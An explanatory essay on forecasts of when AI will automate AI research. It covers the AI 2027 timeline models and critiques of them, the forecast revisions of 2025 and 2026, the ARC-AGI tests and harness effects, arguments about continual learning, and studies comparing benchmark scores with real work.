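Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. The group later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely year when they published the scenario, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

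A separate timelines forecast supported the scenario. It predicted when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system better than their best engineers, and it made the prediction in two ways. One extended METR's time horizon. The other estimated when AI systems would match experts on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and then added a gap term for each way in which the real job is harder than the test. For Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the median terms were roughly as follows:

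| What the test leaves out | Time added |
|---|---|
| Tasks that take people much longer | a year and a half |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 months |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 months |
| Several projects that affect one another | 1 to 2 months |
| Skills specific to AI development | 1 to 2 months |
| Matching people's cost and speed | 7 months |
| Anything else | 5 to 6 months |

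The terms add up to about three and a half years at the pace of progress at the time. The forecast shortened this because AI systems would speed up the research as they improved.

The last term is for gaps that nobody has named. Including it is better than pretending that the list is complete, but no test can show whether six months is the right amount. Forecasters can show this uncertainty by giving a wide range, which raises the average much more than the median. Suppose a forecaster puts the median gap at 6 months, with an 80% chance that it lies between 1 and 36 months. If the gap follows a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for quantities that might be several times larger or smaller than expected, its average is about 16 months because of the small chance of a very long delay.

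Gap terms also assume that real work trails the tests by a fixed time, which is true if the tests overstate ability by a constant factor. If the horizon on tests is 100 times as long as the horizon on real work, and both double every four months, real work trails by about 27 months (log₂ 100 × 4). Naam estimates that the *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of research tasks AI systems can handle at an 80% success rate by a factor of more than 100, and that the discrepancy is growing. If the horizon on real work takes eight months to double instead of four, it falls another four months behind with each doubling. A forecaster would then need a slower growth rate for real work, because the lag would eventually exceed any fixed gap term.

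### titotal's critique

In June 2025, titotal criticized the timelines forecast. One of the main criticisms was that part of the forecast assumes each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months, the one after takes about 4, and infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5/0.1). The time horizon, which is a test score, would then become infinite in a finite time, a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

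titotal pointed out that the date then hardly depends on how capable AI systems are today. On this assumption, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. A system with a horizon of one hour would reach a working month of 167 hours in about 24 months. A system that could manage only one-second tasks would get there in 39 months, just 15 months later. With steady doublings of 4.5 months, the waits would be 33 and 86 months. So the assumption about acceleration largely determined the result, and titotal thought there was too little evidence for it.

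Lifland accepted some corrections and revised the forecast, but he defended the idea that doublings will speed up. People can do tasks of almost any length by breaking them up and checking their progress. An AI system that could match people at every length would have an infinite horizon, which doublings at a steady rate would never reach. This is a reasonable argument that doublings will speed up at some point, but it doesn't show that they have started to, or that each will take 10% less time than the last.

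In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded much of the problem when it listed two "huge weaknesses" of basing forecasts on time horizons. The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of programming, or whether any finite one does. The second is that people who disagree about acceleration can get vastly different dates.

### Forecasts through 2025 and 2026

Lifland had not fully trusted the gap terms even in 2025. The forecasting model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, because he suspected that the calculation had missed things. FutureSearch, a company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, was more cautious still and named 2032. Over 2025 the others moved towards it, as progress was slower than they had expected and their calculations improved. They reversed direction in 2026:

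| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | later |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI system that a leading company would keep even if it had to give up all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher has to meet a higher standard, because the company would have to choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's April figure comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that companies move as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out pauses and regulation.

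The group also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which quantities it counted and how it combined them. The scenario's largest error was its prediction of how prominent AI would be in public opinion. It also predicted that the Chinese government would push to consolidate its AI projects, which had apparently not happened.

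Kokotajlo adjusts his forecast for the pace of progress so far by assuming that the rest of the scenario will arrive correspondingly late. He doesn't need to list the aspects of intelligence that the forecast leaves out, because the pace already reflects whatever has slowed progress. But this adjustment would not account for a bottleneck that has yet to take effect.

In August the group added a measure that should reflect omitted aspects better than a test does. This measure, coding uplift, is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI help. If an AI system lacks judgement or forgets what it learned last week, its users lose time correcting it, which lowers the uplift. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one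 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

This calculation depends heavily on its starting value, which is uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. If the uplift were 1.04, the wait would be about 44 months, ending in 2030. His higher estimate is based partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own speed, and he thinks they probably overestimate it.

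Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, saw a different risk, that unreliable judgement and difficulty getting AI systems to do what people intend might become bottlenecks. Both have already lowered the uplift, so the trend includes their effect so far. But if AI systems improve more slowly in these areas than in technical skill, these problems could limit progress more and more, and the trend would slow.

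Forecasts based on uplift, on revenue and on time horizons gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three forecasts, which also rely on the same account of how AI capabilities grow. If that account leaves something out, all three could be wrong in the same way.

The forecasters also make adjustments that are not in their models' formulas. The AI Futures Project quotes Lifland's guess that, apart from explicit inputs, his biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo about when the automated coder would arrive was "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that progress in programming agents pointed to 2027 or perhaps 2028, and Lifland felt that it would take longer. Such feelings may reflect real experience of what AI systems lack, but other forecasters cannot check them.

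### The surprise of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI systems able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast in July for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

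The main reason for the change was a report by METR on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this happening by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, which was the most aggressive.

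One of their responses was to keep the forecasting model and discard every simulated future that did not match METR's estimates. The remaining futures put the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027. This method is sound if the model's structure is basically right, because every remaining future depends on that structure. But a surprise as large as the acceleration is evidence that the structure is wrong. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% sure that the structure was right, and had given the acceleration a 4% chance if it was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. After seeing the acceleration, the forecaster should be only 44% sure that the structure is right (0.032/0.072).

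Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. They also made several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extended the trend in research taste, the judgement that good researchers use. The group had already adjusted its estimates of research taste in August because of early results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI systems for it. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) notes that P-Zero's test covers designing experiments and interpreting results but not choosing the problem, so a forecast that relies on the test omits that part of a researcher's judgement.

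Other forecasters gave the report less weight. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought people should already have expected much of what METR found, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam complained that Anthropic had made METR redact the most compelling evidence. He also cited an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI caused less of it, and there is less reason to expect the acceleration to reinforce itself.

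### How each treatment changes the date and the spread

A small example separates the effects. Suppose that a forecasting model considers waits of 3, 4 and 5 years equally likely. The forecaster suspects that it leaves something out and can respond in several ways:

| Treatment | Equally likely waits, in years | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3–5 |
| Add a fixed gap of 1 year | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 4–6 |
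| Add an uncertain gap of 0, 1 or 5 years | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 3–10 |
| Widen the range in both directions | 1, 4, 7 | 4 | 1–7 |

A fixed gap changes the forecast date without making the forecaster less confident. An uncertain gap has the same effect on the median but also makes very late dates possible. Widening the range doesn't change the median and, unlike either gap, allows for an unexpectedly early date.

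Halstead's adjustment in August resembled an allowance for an uncertain gap. The forecasting model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these figures to 60% and 80% because he thought them too confident. A forecaster could reach the same numbers by assuming a one-in-six chance of a hidden requirement that would cut the probabilities to 10% and 30%. The adjustment doubled the chance that the automated coder will not arrive by January 2035, from about 10% to 20%. For the later step from an automated coder to broader abilities, Halstead sometimes set a minimum of six months, in case some stages of research have to wait for others, and sometimes a maximum, because the calculation left out AI's help in designing and making chips.

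Allowing for more delay does not always seem to make a forecast more accurate. In August 2026, Lifland thought 2030 was a more accurate date for the superhuman coder than December 2028, so his extra caution seemed wise to him. By November he expected an even more capable system in 2027, which would make both dates too late. Cotra's allowance for unmeasured difficulties also now seems to have moved her forecast in the wrong direction.

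## Tests built to isolate missing abilities

Critics of AI have named many abilities that they say AI systems lack, and researchers have built tests for some of them. AI systems usually failed these tests at first and passed them months or years later. A pass doesn't prove that a system has the ability, because it may have reached the right answers another way.

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed an early test of this kind, for common sense. It uses pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after the AI researcher Terry Winograd. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which object is meant, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of how objects fit into containers. People find such sentences easy. In a 2016 contest the best program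 got 58% right, not much better than guessing, but by 2019 large language models with extra training on similar sentences scored above 90%.

These language models still made elementary mistakes on other tasks, so few researchers concluded that they had common sense. Word associations can also give away the answers to some of the test sentences. If a racing car overtakes a bus because "it" was going fast, a program can work out that "it" is the racing car just because "fast" appeared more often near "racing car" than near "bus" in its training text. Levesque and his colleagues tried to avoid such sentences, but a network trained on billions of words can pick up associations that no person would notice.

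### The ARC-AGI tests

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC, a set of puzzles that he hoped nobody could solve from memory. The Decoder's *1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research* reports his view that systems such as GPT-4o memorise millions of patterns and apply them to new inputs, which fails when a problem is unfamiliar. Chollet sees intelligence as the ability to adapt to the unexpected.

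Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green outlines on a black background, and the second is the same except that every closed outline is filled with yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the matching second grid, cell by cell. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules involve only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

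GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation.

A much smaller program has also done fairly well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a network from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The training data contained no text, only ARC puzzles, including the worked examples for the ones the network had to solve. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles, so that score evidently doesn't require anything like general intelligence. This may not be a defect in the test, though. Vakde chose ARC to find out how much a network can learn from only about a thousand puzzles, and learning from little data is close to what Chollet wanted to measure.

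Vakde's network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation that now runs the tests, released in March 2025. It has the same format as the earlier test, but the puzzles are more complex. To check that people could solve them, the foundation tested more than 400 people in San Diego. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said at an AI Engineer conference that every puzzle was solved by at least some participants, but not every participant solved them all. The 100% usually quoted for humans is therefore the whole group's combined result, and a typical participant would score lower.

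In May 2025 the best AI systems scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize contest that year attracted 1,455 teams, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best entry scored 24%. They identify the refinement loop, in which a program proposes a solution to a puzzle and repeatedly revises it using feedback, as the year's main advance. The best commercial system that ARC Prize had verified by the end of the contest scored 37.6%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% in its own table of results.

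Both tests give the solver all the necessary information at the start, but in ordinary life people often have to find it themselves. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore consists of turn-based games without instructions. The foundation designed them to test four abilities: exploring, figuring out how the game works, identifying a goal, and planning how to reach it. In one game the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols without being told what the guards do.

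The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it, and an AI system loses credit for using many more. ARC Prize (2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI systems in its launch announcement, and a later revision of its technical report reported 0.50% for the best of them.

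Less than six months later, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set of conditions and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the more favourable conditions Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had wrongly predicted that AI systems would still need more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games. The record of Astra's play shows that it wrote down the rules of each game and its own position in a compact notation that it made up as it played, for example "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

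In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first system to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and that its users were complaining of faults.

### Why one system got two scores

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects an AI system to a test. The harness shows the system each new state of the game, carries out the system's moves, and determines how much of its earlier work the system can still see.

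A game can last for hundreds of moves, and Astra may reason at length before each one. Under the foundation's Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own systems. It also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the record gets too long it condenses it, a step called compaction. The foundation ran Astra under both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort:

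| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort under the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort under the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness, Astra also did worse with low effort than with none. This may be because the Standard harness discards hidden reasoning, so a system that does none loses nothing.

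OpenAI had already noticed the effect in July, when retained reasoning and compaction tripled the scores of an earlier system, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With both settings enabled, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier system on the official leaderboard had got past the first. So some of the failures in the spring came from an inability to remember rather than an inability to explore.

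With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a difference due to the AI systems rather than the harness. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, so the gap they reported also includes the effect of the harness.

A harness can also contain the solution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness that the foundation filled with as much human intelligence as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, when frontier systems without such help still scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games, but its score on another game stayed at 0%. The researchers had evidently supplied knowledge of particular games, not a general ability to learn new ones. The Provider Adapter gives Astra a better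 memory but no advice about the games, so Astra's high score with it is much better evidence about Astra itself.

The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, which also lets the foundation compare systems from different companies. But the people who set the human baseline did not have to forget their reasoning after each move. A forecaster interested in what firms can do with Astra should also prefer the higher score, since firms can use the memory features too. The lower score is better for measuring progress from one system to the next, because the conditions stay the same.

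### What a passed test shows

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the point at which AGI was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported his remark alongside objections from outside researchers. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. It describes the games as closed worlds with fixed goals, where the same action always has the same effect, and it had said when it released them that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

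The high score could mean that the critics' objection no longer holds, because AI systems have acquired the ability or turned out not to need it. It could also mean that the test failed to measure the ability, and that lacking it may still delay AGI. People can easily choose whichever interpretation suits them.

In the earlier example, a forecaster saw a 20% chance of a gap, and a pass on a test that would catch the gap 90% of the time reduced that chance to 2.4%. Suppose instead that a system with the gap has an even chance of passing by some shortcut. A pass then lowers the probability only to about 11% (0.1/0.9). Passing a second test that is open to the same shortcut leaves it at 11%, while passing one with an unrelated weakness of the same size lowers it to about 6% (0.05/0.85). A forecaster therefore learns more from a different kind of test than from a higher score on the same one.

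ARC-AGI-2 provided such a check on the original puzzles. The version of o3 that OpenAI released solved about half of those puzzles but only 3.0% of the new ones, although people could solve both. Much of what had helped o3 on the old puzzles did not carry over, which supports the second reading for that system. Astra's results support the first reading better, because it also did well on games that look nothing like the grid puzzles. They would be stronger evidence if Astra had played the games on their release day. By September, developers had known the format for months and could have trained their systems on similar games, even though the official score comes from private games.

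Researchers can also examine how a system reached its answers. Astra's notes include rules it had worked out during play, which would be odd if it had merely recognised the games. Researchers can then check whether the failures that first led critics to suspect a gap also disappear from ordinary work. It is harder to tell whether a system has acquired an ability or manages without it, but a forecaster who only wants to know what systems will do can often leave that question open.

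Another failure or high score is usually weak evidence about general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They discuss image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier give a picture an absurd label by making changes too slight for people to see. Some critics concluded that classifiers only appear to have learned concepts, but a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that they were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which people don't take as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

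They apply the same standard to success. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but that doesn't mean they have the other abilities that tend to go with a high IQ in people. By this standard, neither a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 nor users' complaints show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is generally intelligent.

This is a good argument against quick verdicts, but a forecaster can't dismiss every odd failure as a blind spot, because how much a failure affects the date of AGI depends on which work it prevents. A system that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle can still write software, but one that can't tell whether its own experiment worked will have trouble automating research, even if that is its only weakness.

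### A zero for memory

A puzzle or game usually requires several abilities at once, so a low score doesn't reveal which one is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues tested their ten abilities separately, for up to ten points each:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
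| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that any single score for general intelligence depends on an arbitrary choice of weights also applies to the totals. With other weights, GPT-5's total might have been 45% or 70%, but its score for storing new long-term memories would still have been zero.

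That zero has a different cause from the low scores that rose between 2023 and 2025. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, but the next conversation starts without that text. Developers work around this by giving the system a very long context window or a searchable store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues say these only compensate for the lack of memory, and give no credit for them.

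Retained reasoning and compaction, which greatly raised Astra's score, are compensations of the same general kind. They were enough for games that last a few hundred moves. The main open question about continual learning is whether something like them would be enough for a job that lasts years.

### Whether a system trained by imitation can go on learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers on continual learning spent years on the wrong problems. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly complains that recent discussions treat continual learning as a matter of not losing information, when he thinks the harder part is building new knowledge. He says no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a fifteen-year-old grows into a world expert.

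Byrnes's examples of real continual learning are the human brain and programs such as AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Each chooses actions and has a rule for permanently changing its weights to improve its later actions. Such a system can start from almost nothing, build new knowledge on old, and discover things that nobody has shown it.

Language models get most of their initial training by imitation, in that they learn to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Byrnes asks whether a system could learn to learn in the same way, and imagines the following experiment:

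1. A program starts out hopeless at the video game Breakout and improves over a million steps by adjusting its weights.
2. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, watches and learns to predict the program's next move at every stage.
3. The experimenter freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play on by itself.

The original program would go on improving if it kept running, but Byrnes predicts that the transformer would not get much beyond what it had seen. To do so, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights while its own weights stayed fixed. He accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible program and find the one it was watching. In practice, he argues, the only way to find out what a large learning program will know after millions of steps is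 to run the steps, which means running a learning program rather than imitating one.

The argument does not show that language models will never lead to AGI, and Byrnes says he isn't claiming that. He expects that someone will eventually invent true continual learning, and that it will involve real changes to the weights.

Several readers replied that a language model doesn't have to do all its learning inside a frozen network, because it can write notes to itself and read them later. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment. Suppose a company removes all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it from a language model's training text. After training, the company puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books, however many notes it wrote.

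Byrnes's reason is that a transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers, each of which uses the results of the layers before it. Some concepts depend on others, as eigenvectors depend on matrices, so a long chain of new concepts may need more steps than there are layers. The model can write down a conclusion and read it at the next step, but it then has to interpret the note from scratch with the same weights. Byrnes likens the notes to more pages of a textbook that the model can't follow. A human student's brain changes as she works through the book, so she can later understand sentences that meant nothing to her at first.

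One reader accepted that present systems would fail this test but thought a future one might pass. A well-written note could put a new concept in terms that the early layers can process immediately, leaving the later layers free to build on it. Developers could train a system to write such notes by rewarding it when the notes helped, though the reader conceded that this might be very inefficient. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a similar training scheme, in which the system would do one task, write notes, and then use them on other tasks. Its score would depend on how it did on both similar and dissimilar tasks, with a penalty for long notes. The author had not yet tried the scheme.

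Another reader blamed the transformer's limited depth rather than imitation. A network that carried a large internal state from step to step might be able to imitate a learning process. One reader built a small network of this kind and trained it to copy a simple method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The network was trained on runs of 50 steps but kept learning successfully up to step 100. This shows that a network can imitate some learning rules beyond the length it was trained on. But the slot-machine method needs little more than a running tally for each machine, and Byrnes's argument concerns learning on a far larger scale.

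The published research that readers cited supported them less than it first appeared to. One reader mentioned a paper in which a network had watched another program learn and then seemed to outdo it. Byrnes asked whether the network had ever done better than the best play in its training data. The reader looked again and conceded that he had misread the graph, which didn't show that it had. Byrnes compared the network to someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video game opponent, then uses the friend's strategy to win in five minutes. That person has learned how to beat the opponent without learning how to learn.

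In February 2026, the company Sakana AI reported a different approach. It trained a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of adjustments to a language model's weights, so that the model can use the document's contents without having them in its context window. Byrnes thought the idea clever but denied that it was continual learning in his sense. Its defenders suggested that much larger adjustments might qualify. If that worked, it would remove the obstacle Byrnes describes, though it would not refute his title, because the new knowledge would come from changes to the weights. Developers would still have to turn a system's experience at work into useful training material and keep new lessons from damaging old skills.

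### How a test of continual learning could work

Byrnes's proposed experiment with linear algebra would be a good test of his claim, but nobody has run it. It would require training a large language model from scratch on text with linear algebra removed, and the filtering would be difficult because linear algebra appears in so much of science and engineering.

Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, is working on more practical tests. He complains that researchers constantly discuss how capable AI systems are but hardly ever measure how much they learn. The usual tests are static, so a system gets no credit for improving from one question to the next.

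A fairer measure would compare a system that keeps its experience with an identical one that loses it after every task. Suppose the first gets 60% of the early tasks right and 75% of the later ones, while the second goes from 60% to 70% because the later tasks are easier. Experience then accounts for only five points of the first system's fifteen-point gain. The test would also need to run for a long time, since notes might work well for a week but fail after a year, when there are too many to read or they depend on concepts the system never properly learned.

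Even if AI systems failed such a test, some kinds of forecast might not need later dates. The reader who defended notes also argued that AI research may not require learning as deep as the invention of linear algebra. The relevant mathematics, statistics and engineering already exist, and language models have absorbed them in training. Byrnes makes a similar point about the programming tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. He says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour task without learning anything new, just by recombining what they knew.

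Another commenter, who had long agreed with Byrnes that learning within the context window would not be enough, said this belief had made his predictions worse overall. He now leaned towards betting that small changes, such as periodically retraining a system on its own work, would be enough. One person's record is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a real limitation means AGI will arrive late.

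A system that falls short of AGI only because it can't store new memories might still be able to automate much of AI research, including research on continual learning. In that case, the missing ability would delay AGI by less time than human researchers would need to develop it without the system's help.

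## What working systems show

If test scores already reflect the effects of whatever they leave out, AI systems should improve at real work as fast as their scores rise. If the work lags, the systems may lack an ability that the tests don't require, the tests may accept work that nobody could use, or people may be slow to use systems that do their part well. Slow adoption would delay the economic effects of AI but not AGI itself. Either of the other two explanations would mean that AI systems are further from AGI than their scores suggest.

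A forecaster also needs to know whether the gap is widening, because a fixed gap term would then eventually be too small.

### Messier tasks

METR looked for such a gap in the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 features that make real work messier than a test. For example, a mistake may be impossible to undo, the surroundings may change while the AI system is working, or there may be no way to check an answer. METR's tasks had an average of 3.2 of these features.

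Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But AI systems improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates for both kinds rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, so the gap between them stayed roughly constant.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no system succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been METR's main result. That is a fair complaint about how capable the systems were, but the date of AGI also depends on how fast they improve. A more serious problem for forecasters is that even METR's messiest tasks were fairly clean. None scored above 8 for messiness, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would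 score between 9 and 15. Nobody knows whether the trends also match for work that messy.

The lower success rates suggest that something is missing, but it is hard to say what. The raters chose features they expected to trouble the AI systems of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect of messiness. Features that make a task harder for people can also help an AI system. In one experiment, METR took a task that involved searching files and gave the files meaningless names. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it and guessed.

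Some of the shortfall may come from being new to the job. METR asked contractors to fix problems in its code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but much worse than the maintainers' times did. A maintainer took less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, but AI systems failed that task 30 times out of 30. If the time horizon is 5 to 18 times shorter when measured against people who know the code, and doubles every four months, then AI systems are about 9 to 17 months behind where the contractors' times would put them. A new employee catches up by learning the code over weeks, so closing the gap may depend on continual learning.

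### Code that passes tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. An AI system gets credit if its fix passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer also has to approve the fix before adding it to the software.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI systems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of the fixes had passed the automatic tests. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also had them review 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, and they approved 68%. METR divided each system's approval rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and the maintainers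 would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed.

Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests were too weak to catch this. The maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, such as code that was verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. These rejections may not reflect a lack of ability, because the systems had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks that better instructions could resolve many of the remaining problems. An earlier METR study compared test results with code review on only 18 tasks, with a single AI system and METR's own staff as reviewers.

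Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a correct fix that works differently. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one.

Approval rates also rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the gap could plausibly be doing anything from narrowing by 1 point a year to widening by 20. When METR included only systems that had been the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the gap seemed to be closing. The newest system in the study came out in September 2025, so the data do not show whether the gap has closed since then.

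### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index provides a broader comparison, using 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, such as floor plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Reviewers compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

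The best system completed 2.5% of the projects when the index began in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, gives the scores of 10 November. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. Astra had a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in its more favourable conditions, but completed only about half as many projects as Fable 5.2.

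The gap between AI systems and freelancers is closing quickly. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, says the score is doubling every three months, but that cannot last because the score cannot exceed 100%. A forecaster can avoid this limit by extrapolating the odds of success instead. They rose about 27-fold in a little over a year, from 1:39 to about 0.7:1. At that rate they would reach 9:1, a score of 90%, in about ten months. This assumes that the remaining projects are only harder, and don't require something that AI systems still lack. Projects with many files that must be consistent, such as a 3D model of a house, have so far been the most difficult.

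Some of the progress came from better tools and more spending, not from the AI systems themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $30 for the first systems. It could also use more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticised its work until that agent was satisfied or the money ran out.

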